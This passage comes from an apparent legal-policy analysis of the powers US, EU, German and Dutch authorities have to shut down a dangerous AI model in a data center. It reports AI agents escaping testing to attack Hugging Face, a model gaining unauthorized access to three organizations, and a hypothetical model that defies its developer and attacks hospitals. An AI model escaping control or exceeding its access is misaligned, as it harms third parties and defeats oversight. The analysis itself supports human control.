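Agents could secure a campus with a million chips and shut down the servers listed in the warrant, even though they couldn't carry the hardware away. This may be the federal government's best way to shut down the Texas site, provided the model has probably been involved in a crime. But warrants are for investigating crimes and seizing the things used to commit them. If officials only wanted to turn off a model and had no interest in a prosecution, the developer could ask a judge to order its property returned.

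### The suits of 2026

Plaintiffs in three pending lawsuits have asked state judges to restrict AI development. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes Florida's request, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the nonprofits' request, and *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes California's.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Date | What the plaintiff wants |
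|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Sued in June; asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September | No new models without independent safeguards; no minors on ChatGPT |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | 12 November | No development or deployment of new models |
| California | OpenAI | 16 November | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance, plus penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

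The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face in July. The suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the suit is about how OpenAI tests its models, a judge who rules for the state could well order safer testing without closing any data centers.

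The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reported that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued, and that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing but had made only 27 public. If each incident counted once against each entity, the total would be a little over $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect customer data.

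California also says it has struggled to get information from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted messages. The state sued almost seven weeks after issuing one of those subpoenas on 30 September, whereas officials seeking a restraining order would have only hours to find their evidence.

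The nonprofits ask for much more on a weaker legal basis. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes very badly. It also lists incidents in which AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, other people's systems.

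Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a suit by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna. The requested freeze is harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges that five practices are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Hacking is already illegal, but no US statute forbids developing superintelligence. A judge who accepted only the hacking claim would probably order something much narrower than a freeze, and even a freeze on new models would leave the existing ones running.

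No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by 13 November. Defendants in California have at least 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so no answer was due in either California case by 5 December.

Courts can be slow to rule even on urgent requests. Florida's motion was still pending after more than six weeks, Bot Mutiny noted, citing Reuters. In it, Florida quotes executives' public support for regulation and argues that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that after Florida's filing the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. If so, training stopped without a ruling, although a summer of hacking incidents had given OpenAI other reasons to pause.

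Mealey's reported in September, in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), that a federal judge had returned the case to state court for lack of jurisdiction. A developer facing an emergency suit could also move the case to federal court, and the state judge would then have to stop work on it until it came back. Any order the state judge had already issued would stay in force, so a state that wants to halt a model would do better to get its restraining order before the developer moves the case.

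### What a governor can order

Governors can use emergency powers without suing anyone. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property is likely to be more than any one city or county can handle. The Act's examples include fire, epidemic, energy shortages and cyberterrorism, and it also covers "other conditions". An AI model attacking hospitals around the state would almost certainly qualify. The governor must also have a request from local officials or find that local authority is inadequate.

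The proclamation takes effect as soon as the governor issues it. Within the area it covers, the governor can use all of the state's police power, meaning its general power to protect health and safety. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act in March 2020 to order most Californians to stay at home, effective the same day. In 2021 a state appeals court confirmed that the Act lets a governor issue new rules with the force of law.

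The governor can also "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel" that the emergency requires, if the state pays the reasonable value. In a data center, this could include the servers, the generators and the engineers who know how to turn them off. The Act exempts newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters from commandeering, but not computing companies.

Disobeying an order under the Act is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. The penalty matters less when the state can take control of the property. The emergency has no fixed end date, but the governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it without the governor's consent.

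Federal law can override a governor's emergency order. In February 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Governor Gray Davis commandeered two utilities' contracts for future power before a trading exchange could sell them off. Later that year, a federal appeals court held that the order conflicted with federal control of wholesale electricity. An AI developer would argue that a shutdown order creates a similar conflict, but its argument would be weaker because there is no federal law on running AI models.

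California's Act could matter even though the test case has no site there, because several leading developers have their headquarters in San Francisco. The governor could order staff in the city to shut down a model running in another state. Nobody has tested whether the Act allows this, and the developer in the test case might tell its staff to refuse.

The Texas Disaster Act similarly lets the state's governor commandeer private property, with compensation. It covers widespread or severe damage that has occurred or is imminent, and explicitly includes cybersecurity events. Within 24 hours, the governor could declare a disaster, take over the campus and send state police with engineers to shut it down. The declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it.

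This power to enter the Texas campus is clearer than any in the federal statutes on production, sanctions, exports or electricity. But it belongs to the governor, and the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out federal policy. US officials would have to persuade the governor to act against a large Texas employer based on evidence that the developer disputes.

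### When a president acts without a statute

If no statute fits, a president might order the shutdown anyway, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown* is the main obstacle. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman cited no specific statute and relied on his general constitutional powers. On 2 June, the Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful because the president's power has to come from Congress or the Constitution.

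Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman's seizure fell into the last category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

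A developer would argue that an AI shutdown belongs in the same category, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953 and has attached conditions to the other emergency powers. The government would answer that Congress has never considered this kind of danger, so its silence should not count as a refusal. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court allowed President Carter's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted similar deals. That argument would work better for a brief halt during an attack than for an open-ended closure.

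The courts were slow to end the government's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown*. One judge refused the steel companies a restraining order on 9 April. Another ruled for them on 29 April, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day, and the government kept control until the Supreme Court's decision, 55 days after the seizure. More recent challengers have won relief sooner. WeChat's users blocked a ban before it began, and Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon in 17 days.

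### Does the owner get a hearing?

The Constitution bars the federal and state governments from taking away property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a coal mine at once if they found an imminent danger to the public.

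The mining law set an objective standard for closing a mine, and a company that asked for temporary relief got an answer within five days. An AI shutdown order that cited an unexplained security threat and set no hearing date would be much easier to challenge in court. Judges would probably uphold the first day of the closure because the government has such a strong interest in stopping an attack. They would become less willing to uphold it the longer it lasted, especially if officials still refused to show the developer any evidence.

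### Who pays for the closure?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the sum could be very large. At the earlier estimate of about $48 million a day for the largest campus, a 30-day closure would cost about $1.4 billion in computing alone.

The government's best precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), which arose from a wartime order that closed gold mines from October 1942 until the middle of 1945. Some owners sued for compensation. The Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, reasoning that the government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment and that owners had to bear some economic losses in wartime. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the government had in effect taken the mines by ordering them to stop work.

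The result was different when the government took possession. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court awarded a mining company its losses from when the government ran its mine in 1943 to avert a strike. Officials therefore have a financial reason to order the Virginia cloud provider to stop the model rather than take over its building. In Texas, where someone may have to enter the building, the commandeering law requires compensation anyway. The government usually owes nothing for a seizure under a criminal warrant, because courts treat it as law enforcement.

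An order to turn off a model resembles the order in *Central Eureka* in one important way, since the owner keeps the property and only has to stop using it. The developer's claim for compensation may even be weaker than the miners' was, because gold mining was harmless and courts have long held that the government need not pay for stopping a dangerous use of property.

The precedent fits badly in other respects. The Court relied on the demands of a world war, but an AI emergency might happen in peacetime. AI chips also lose value quickly as newer ones arrive, unlike gold left in the ground. The 1942 order covered a whole industry, whereas an order against one company would look more like singling it out. Other tenants in the same building would have a stronger claim than the developer, since their work wasn't dangerous.

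To decide whether an owner is owed compensation for a long peacetime closure, a court would probably weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Owners often lose under that test when a restriction is temporary. But in 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions, even though the agency that imposed it had exceeded its authority. The government might therefore owe compensation even for an unlawful AI shutdown.

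Companies normally bring large compensation claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't cancel a shutdown order, so winning a claim would not restart the data center. A claim can also take years. The gold mine owners got their final ruling 16 years after their mines closed.

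## Can EU law on AI and critical infrastructure close a data center?

EU officials have no clear power to close a data center. They can order an AI model off the European market, and since August 2026 they may be able to do so urgently. But the EU's AI Act mostly governs what companies sell or put to use, so a developer could withdraw its model from customers and keep running it internally. EU laws on critical infrastructure cover many data centers, but lawmakers wrote them to keep those centers running.

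### Who is responsible for security

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act is based mainly on the EU's power to harmonize national rules so that companies can trade across borders. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, is based on the same power.

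The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can therefore act against a model that breaks the AI Act, but it can't send German police into a data center to protect German security. Germany can act for its own security, since the AI Act leaves national security to member states. But it would need evidence of a real threat, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. Without that evidence, a German ban could conflict with the AI Act, which aims to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems.

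### Taking a model off the market

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

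The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the current text of the main enforcement power. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its AI model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes in those talks binding.

Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and well-supported concern. *Article 92* lets it appoint outside experts and demand access to the model for the evaluation. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission requests a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, withdrawal could therefore be the quickest request to make, even though it is the harshest, but a court would still expect the Commission to explain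 why a milder measure would not be enough.

A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. But the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so during the test case's 24 hours it could only threaten a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

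These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The Commission's urgent power

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, gives the European Commission a faster power. Article 5(3) lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, and needs only prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

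The Commission could try to issue such an order within a day, but the order would be open to challenge. The procedural rules implement two articles of the AI Act, one on evaluating models and the other on procedures for fines, and neither article mentions emergency bans. A developer could argue that the Commission has used the rules to give itself a power that Parliament and the member states never approved.

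The Commission's best answer is the Court of Justice's 1980 ruling in *Camera Care*. The competition law at issue let the Commission end violations but did not mention interim measures. The court held that the Commission could take them anyway, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to be useful. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to Article 93, but the competition law let the Commission require companies to stop, whereas Article 93 refers to requests.

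The penalty for ignoring interim measures is also uncertain. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring an Article 93 request but does not mention interim measures, so a careful Commission would issue the request and the measures together.

Competition cases suggest that an interim order can take months. In 2019 the Commission used its interim power in competition law for the first time in 18 years, against the chipmaker Broadcom, and took 16 weeks from opening the case to issuing the order. If a developer challenged an interim order in court, the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

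### Orders against AI systems

The AI Act treats AI models separately from the systems built on them, such as chatbots and agents. Regulation 2026/1744 put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It also gave the office the powers that national inspectors have under a 2019 EU law on product safety.

That law lets officials order a company to withdraw a product, destroy it or otherwise make it inoperable. Ordering a company to make an AI agent inoperable is the closest thing in EU law to ordering it to turn one off. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, officials can also require online service companies to block access to the website or app through which people use the product.

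The European Parliament and Council also authorized daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. AI Office inspectors may enter the company's premises and seal them, with police help if necessary, but only for as long as the inspection requires. In some countries they need a judge's permission first.

To act under the AI Act, officials generally need to show that a system breaks the Act or endangers its users' health or safety, and a model that attacks a bank may do neither. The rules for high-risk systems would give officials more to enforce, including the requirement for a "stop" button that Perez discusses. But the July amendments delayed those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

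The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the procedure national authorities follow for risky AI systems. They evaluate the system and, if it breaks the Act, give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, they can provisionally ban the system in their own country. Other member states and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

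But a national authority cannot use this procedure against a system that only the AI Office supervises. It must ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. National powers matter more when one company builds an agent on another company's model, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical hacking case.

| Power | Who uses it | What they must show | Time the company gets first |
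|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 request to withdraw a model | Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | None stated |
| Interim measure against a model | Commission | A prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | None stated |
| Product safety order against a system | AI Office | A breach, or a danger to users' health or safety | 10 working days to comment, unless the case is too urgent |
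| Article 79 order against a system | National authority | A breach, after an evaluation | Up to 15 working days to correct it |

### What a withdrawal leaves running

A developer that withdraws its model from the EU market has to stop supplying it to customers there, but doesn't have to delete the model, stop training the next one or turn off any servers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked users in Italy within about a day and kept the service running elsewhere. It restored access in Italy four weeks later.

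The Frankfurt servers in the test case could likewise keep running the model for customers outside the EU or for the developer's own staff. According to one of the AI Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, the duties on models don't apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

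The first enforcement cases will probably test this exemption. In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Lawyers argue that the exemption places the companies' testing outside the Act, and tech companies dispute whether the rules apply at all before a model's launch (Euronews, 2026).

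The Commission could reasonably reply that an agent that breaks into a real company is operating outside the laboratory. Its 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer's duty to control risks could start well before release.

If the Commission won that argument, it might ask the developer to pause training or internal use under Article 93, which lets it request risk-reducing measures. That would require an evaluation first. The Commission could not use Article 93 to make the Frankfurt building's operator cut the electricity, because a colocation company that only provides space and power has no duties under the AI Act.

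### Which data centers the infrastructure laws cover

Two EU directives from 2022 apply more directly to data centers. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, covers 11 sectors of high criticality, including digital infrastructure. In that sector, it applies to medium-sized and large companies that provide data center or cloud services. Colocation is covered, but a company that owns and runs a data center only for its own work does not count as a data center provider. An AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet may instead count as a cloud provider.

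NIS2 requires these companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Authorities can warn the most important companies, which the directive calls essential entities, or give them binding instructions, including to prevent or fix an incident. They normally have to let the company comment first, but can skip that step if it would delay an urgent response.

If instructions don't work, the authority sets a deadline for the company to comply. If the company misses it, the authority can suspend a certificate or authorization for the service, or ask the responsible body or court to do so. It can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive acting as a manager. Both measures end when the company complies. The threat of suspension to a data center is limited because NIS2 itself does not require a licence to run one.

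The Critical Entities Resilience directive deals with physical dangers such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Member states must identify the companies that provide essential services and make sure they can withstand disruption. But the directive excludes digital infrastructure from its main protection duties and enforcement powers, leaving those matters to NIS2. Germany's version, the KRITIS umbrella act, passed the Bundestag in January 2026 and largely follows this exclusion. The German act therefore gives officials almost no new power over data centers, though it helps them identify which sites are critical.

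The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, doesn't provide a power to close a data center either. It is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving during a crisis. Once the member states' governments have declared an emergency, the Commission can ask companies for information or ask them to prioritize orders for essential goods. It can't order them to stop a service, and the act excludes semiconductors.

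### Applying German law to the Frankfurt site

Germany implemented NIS2 in December 2025 through a revised BSI Act, the law governing its federal cybersecurity office (BSI). The BSI can order an essential company to take the measures needed to prevent or fix a security incident. The operator of a large colocation site would almost certainly qualify as essential, since Germany has treated sites with at least 3.5 megawatts of contracted computing capacity as critical infrastructure.

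But the BSI might not be the right authority. Under NIS2, a data center or cloud company answers mainly to the member state where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. If the building's operator ran its European business from Amsterdam, the Dutch authorities would be in charge, and the BSI could act against the operator only after the Dutch asked for help. The developer's European headquarters might be in Ireland. Officials could lose much of their 24 hours finding out who was responsible and getting a formal request.

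If the BSI were in charge, it would have to connect the order to a security incident. It would have a good case if the model had broken into the building's control systems or was attacking other tenants. An order to cut power to the developer's racks would then serve the law's purpose, because disconnecting a compromised machine is a normal way to contain an attack, and shutting off a few racks might keep the rest of the site running.

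The case would be weaker if the model was attacking a hospital elsewhere while the building worked normally. The BSI could point out that NIS2 also requires companies to limit the effects of incidents on other services. The building's operator would answer that the servers belong to its tenant, that its own systems are secure, and that cutting the servers' power would interrupt a service. If the model had only disobeyed its developer, there might be no incident. Closing the whole building would be very hard to justify in any of these cases unless the attack had spread throughout it.

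The BSI Act also contains a power that predates NIS2 and may be more useful. Since 2021 the BSI has been able to give orders to telecom companies with more than 100,000 customers when there is a specific and serious danger to government networks, critical infrastructure or communications services. It can require them to restrict or block traffic to the source of a disruption. The Federal Network Agency must agree first, and the order takes effect even if the company challenges it.

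This power would suit a case in which a model was visibly attacking German networks. Officials could use it without settling who supervises the building or getting its operator to cooperate. But carriers below the customer threshold could keep serving the site, and the servers would stay on. To have someone enter the building and turn them off, officials would need authority under German police or emergency law.

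## What can EU member states order under their own emergency laws?

In Germany, France and the Netherlands, police or local officials can probably halt a dangerous AI model within hours under their general powers to protect the public. They would need evidence of a danger to people or property, so they might have no power over a model that had only disobeyed its developer. Most national laws on economic emergencies are less suitable than they sound, because they exist to keep goods and energy available. Ireland has the fewest ready-made powers of the four and would probably need a court order or a new law.

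### The Dutch Goods Availability Act

The Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets any Dutch minister give orders about property without asking a judge first. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister used it until September 2025, when Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans invoked it against the chipmaker Nexperia.

The original text, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines goods as property of every kind, including land and intangible things. An order can bind anyone who owns, possesses, uses or otherwise holds the goods, which in a colocation building should include both the operator and the tenant. The minister may forbid or require changes to the goods, their location or their use. Other ministers need the economic affairs minister's agreement. A specific order takes effect when it is delivered to the holder, and it can require action outside the Netherlands.

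The 1952 text also has unusually strong enforcement rules. Inspectors may enter any place they need to, with police help if necessary. If the holder disobeys, the minister can have someone else do the work with the holder's equipment and at the holder's expense, and the holder's staff must help. In urgent cases the minister doesn't have to send a warning. Deliberate disobedience carried up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders, about €45,000. A developer's refusal would therefore be a much smaller obstacle than under the US Defense Production Act.

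A shutdown order would be hard to justify because the minister must judge it necessary to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency, and switching off servers makes computing less available. The minister could argue that the Act allows an order about one piece of property to protect another, such as stopping a model to keep hospital computers working. The wording arguably permits this, but it would be a new use of the Act. An order forbidding the developer to move its servers or delete its logs would fit the Act more naturally. It would preserve the evidence but leave the model running.

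### The order against Nexperia

Nexperia, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned most of it since 2019. The main dates come from Karremans' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a timeline he sent to parliament.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The ministry hears that money, technology and know-how are moving to a foreign company controlled by Nexperia's chief executive |
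| 25 September | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| 30 September | Karremans issues the order but does not announce it |
| 1 October | Several Nexperia directors ask the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, for an inquiry |
| 2 October | The court provisionally suspends the chief executive |
| 4 October | China imposes export controls on Nexperia |
| 6–7 October | The court holds a hearing, after which it puts all but one of the shares under an administrator |
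| 12 October | The order becomes public |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends the order |

The government issued a binding order 12 days after the first reports, though the Act didn't require it to wait. During that time, the ministry gathered more evidence and Karremans consulted senior ministers. He later said he had involved few people because a leak could have triggered the transfers he wanted to prevent.

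According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. In practice, this let Karremans block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) stated that regular production could continue.

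He could not run the company or use the order to remove its chief executive. In a November letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs explained that the order bound the company, not individual employees, and that production and exports had to continue, which is close to the opposite of a shutdown.

The court case filled part of the gap. It was legally separate from the order, and the judges applied a different test, asking whether there were good reasons to doubt that the company was properly managed. They cited conflicts of interest and risks to the company's finances. In Karremans' *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj* (2025), a set of answers to parliament, the minister acknowledged that the order relied heavily on the board's cooperation, especially abroad, where the order worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries. Suspending the chief executive made that cooperation more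 likely, so the state joined the case and supported the directors.

A developer that refused to stop its model would present the same problem, and perhaps none of its directors would be willing to go to court. A public prosecutor can also ask the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry in the public interest. But the court's powers over management apply to Dutch companies, so they would do little against a US developer that only rented space near Amsterdam.

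### What the intervention cost

China's response did far more damage than the order itself. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sends them to Asia, where workers cut, package and test the chips. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan. China then required customers to have export permits for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Delays and uncertainty over the permits caused shortages, and some manufacturers had to stop production.

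Karremans suspended the order after 50 days because China appeared to be granting permits, the court's measures remained in force, and he saw no sign that Nexperia would resume the transfers. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. He maintained that without the order Europe would have lost the last of its capacity to make these chips at Nexperia.

By October 2026 Nexperia had not regained control of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). A Chinese court had frozen Nexperia's shares in five of them, worth about €274 million, and Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan in damages, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026).

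In November 2026 the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and others to stop interfering with Nexperia's business (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

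### Dutch powers for an emergency already under way

The Dutch Goods Availability Act is for preparing for emergencies (ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025, *Bevoegdhedenschema 9*, a guide to Dutch crisis powers). Once an emergency has begun, ministers can use the Requisition Act to take over property or its use, but the government must normally activate that power by royal decree. In extreme urgency, it can rely on unwritten emergency law instead. It must also show that ordinary means, such as renting or buying the property at a reasonable price, would not work. A bill in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, would make emergency laws simpler to activate.

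Mayors can act faster under the Municipalities Act. A mayor faced with a disaster, serious disorder or a well-founded fear of either may give any order needed to limit the danger. The order can depart from other laws, but not from the constitution. If the crisis spreads beyond one municipality, the chair of the regional safety authority takes over this power.

An AI model that disabled hospitals could well cause a disaster in this sense, and the mayor of the town where the servers are located could then order the data center operator to turn them off. This would be less certain if all the victims lived elsewhere. Mayors are used to fires, floods and riots, so a mayor would probably want advice from national cybersecurity officials before closing a large local business.

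### Germany's energy and economic laws

Germany's Energy Security Act of 1975 comes closer than the Dutch Act to letting the state run a company. Parliament amended it in May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, to let the economy ministry put a company that operates critical energy infrastructure under a trustee. The ministry must find a specific danger that the company will stop doing its job and that this will threaten the energy supply. A trusteeship lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it for up to six months at a time.

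In September 2022 the ministry used this power over two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Together they held about 12% of Germany's oil refining capacity. The ministry feared that banks, insurers and other partners would stop doing business with them because of their Russian owner. Rosneft kept its ownership, but the Federal Network Agency became the trustee and took over Rosneft's voting rights, so it could replace managers and give them instructions.

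Rosneft's subsidiaries and their parent companies sued, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship on 14 March 2023, about six months after it began. The court accepted that the ministry had not needed to hear the companies before imposing it. By September 2025 the ministry had renewed the trusteeship six times.

The law covers only energy companies, so officials could not use it to put a trustee in charge of a data center and have staff shut down a model. They could take control of a utility that supplied the Frankfurt site, but the utility might have no good legal reason to disconnect it.

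The same Act allows the government to restrict energy use when supply is at risk. In September 2022, for example, a regulation banned most illuminated advertising at night. A similar rule could limit data centers' electricity use during a shortage, but its purpose would have to be saving energy.

Older laws formally grant broader powers. The Economic Security Act of the 1960s lets the federal government control the production and distribution of goods when supplies are at risk. The government can use the act's main powers only in a state of defense, or after parliament has declared a state of tension or specifically approved their use. Declaring a state of tension, the step before a state of defense, takes a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, which has never done it. A NATO decision can also activate some of these laws if the government consents. None of these procedures is well suited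 to an emergency involving one company's software.

Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act may be more useful. It lets the economy ministry restrict particular dealings with foreigners, or order someone to act, when the country's essential security interests or public order are in danger. The ministry needs the agreement of other ministries, and the order lapses after six months unless a regulation replaces it. On 4 April 2022 the ministry used this Act to put Gazprom Germania under a trustee, three days after the Russian gas company Gazprom announced it was giving up the subsidiary.

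The US developer's contract with the building operator in Frankfurt is foreign trade, so the ministry could try to forbid the operator from supplying the developer with power. This argument would be less direct if the tenant were the developer's German subsidiary. Either way, the ministry would have to show a danger to Germany, and an American warning would help only if it came with evidence.

### Police powers at the Frankfurt site

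The simplest power in Germany belongs to the police. Each state has its own police law, and Hesse's, which covers Frankfurt, lets police and local authorities take the measures necessary to avert a specific danger to public safety. Public safety includes people's health and property, the legal order and the working of public institutions. An officer can give an order orally, and it takes effect immediately. Police can also enter a data center and seize equipment to end a present danger.

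A danger exists when harm is sufficiently likely in the near future. German courts judge this by what a reasonable officer could have known at the time, so an order may be lawful even if the danger later turns out not to have existed. This helps answer the developer's objection in the test case, but Hesse's police would still need more than a phone call from Washington. If they had only a suspicion, they could usually investigate it, such as by securing logs, but would find it harder to justify a full shutdown.

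The strength of the case depends on what the model is doing:

- If it is breaking into a German hospital's network, the danger is plain, whoever or whatever intended it.
- If all its targets are in the United States, police could point out that someone is using servers in Hesse for what German law treats as computer sabotage. The developer would answer that a machine has no criminal intent and that German public safety is not at risk.
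- If it has only ignored its developer's instructions, officials would need evidence that harm is likely to follow.

Police must normally direct their order at whoever caused the danger, or at the owner or holder of the thing that poses it. The developer qualifies because it owns the servers, but it is refusing to act. The building's operator is arguably responsible too, because it controls the electricity to the racks. Even if it is not responsible, police can require an uninvolved person to help against a serious and present danger when they cannot deal with those responsible in time. The operator could cut power to the developer's racks in minutes, and the state might owe the operator compensation.

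An order under the general police power is probably the quickest lawful way to stop the model in Frankfurt. It avoids the question of which country's cybersecurity agency supervises the operator, which could delay an order under the BSI Act. But police may use this power only where no more specific law governs the matter, and the developer would argue that the BSI Act and the EU's AI Act already do. German constitutional law also expects parliament to write specific rules for severe restrictions. When states closed businesses in spring 2020, many courts let them rely on a general clause in the infection control law for a transitional period. Parliament added detailed rules that November. Courts would probably accept a brief halt to an AI model on the same basis, but not a ban lasting months.

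The German state of Hesse has already lost a case over a hasty shutdown. On 18 March 2011, a week after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, its environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to stop the Biblis nuclear plant for three months. Other states did the same with their oldest reactors. RWE complied but sued. In 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful, partly because the ministry had not heard RWE first and had not established the danger that the nuclear law required for such an order. RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages. By then, a new law had permanently closed Biblis.

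If there is evidence of a crime, prosecutors can also ask a judge to order the seizure of servers. In urgent cases, prosecutors or police can seize them first and ask a judge afterward. In September 2019, more than 600 officers raided CyberBunker, a data center in a former military bunker in western Germany that hosted illegal online markets, and seized about 200 servers. The investigation had taken almost five years, although most of that time went into building a criminal case.

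### French requisitions

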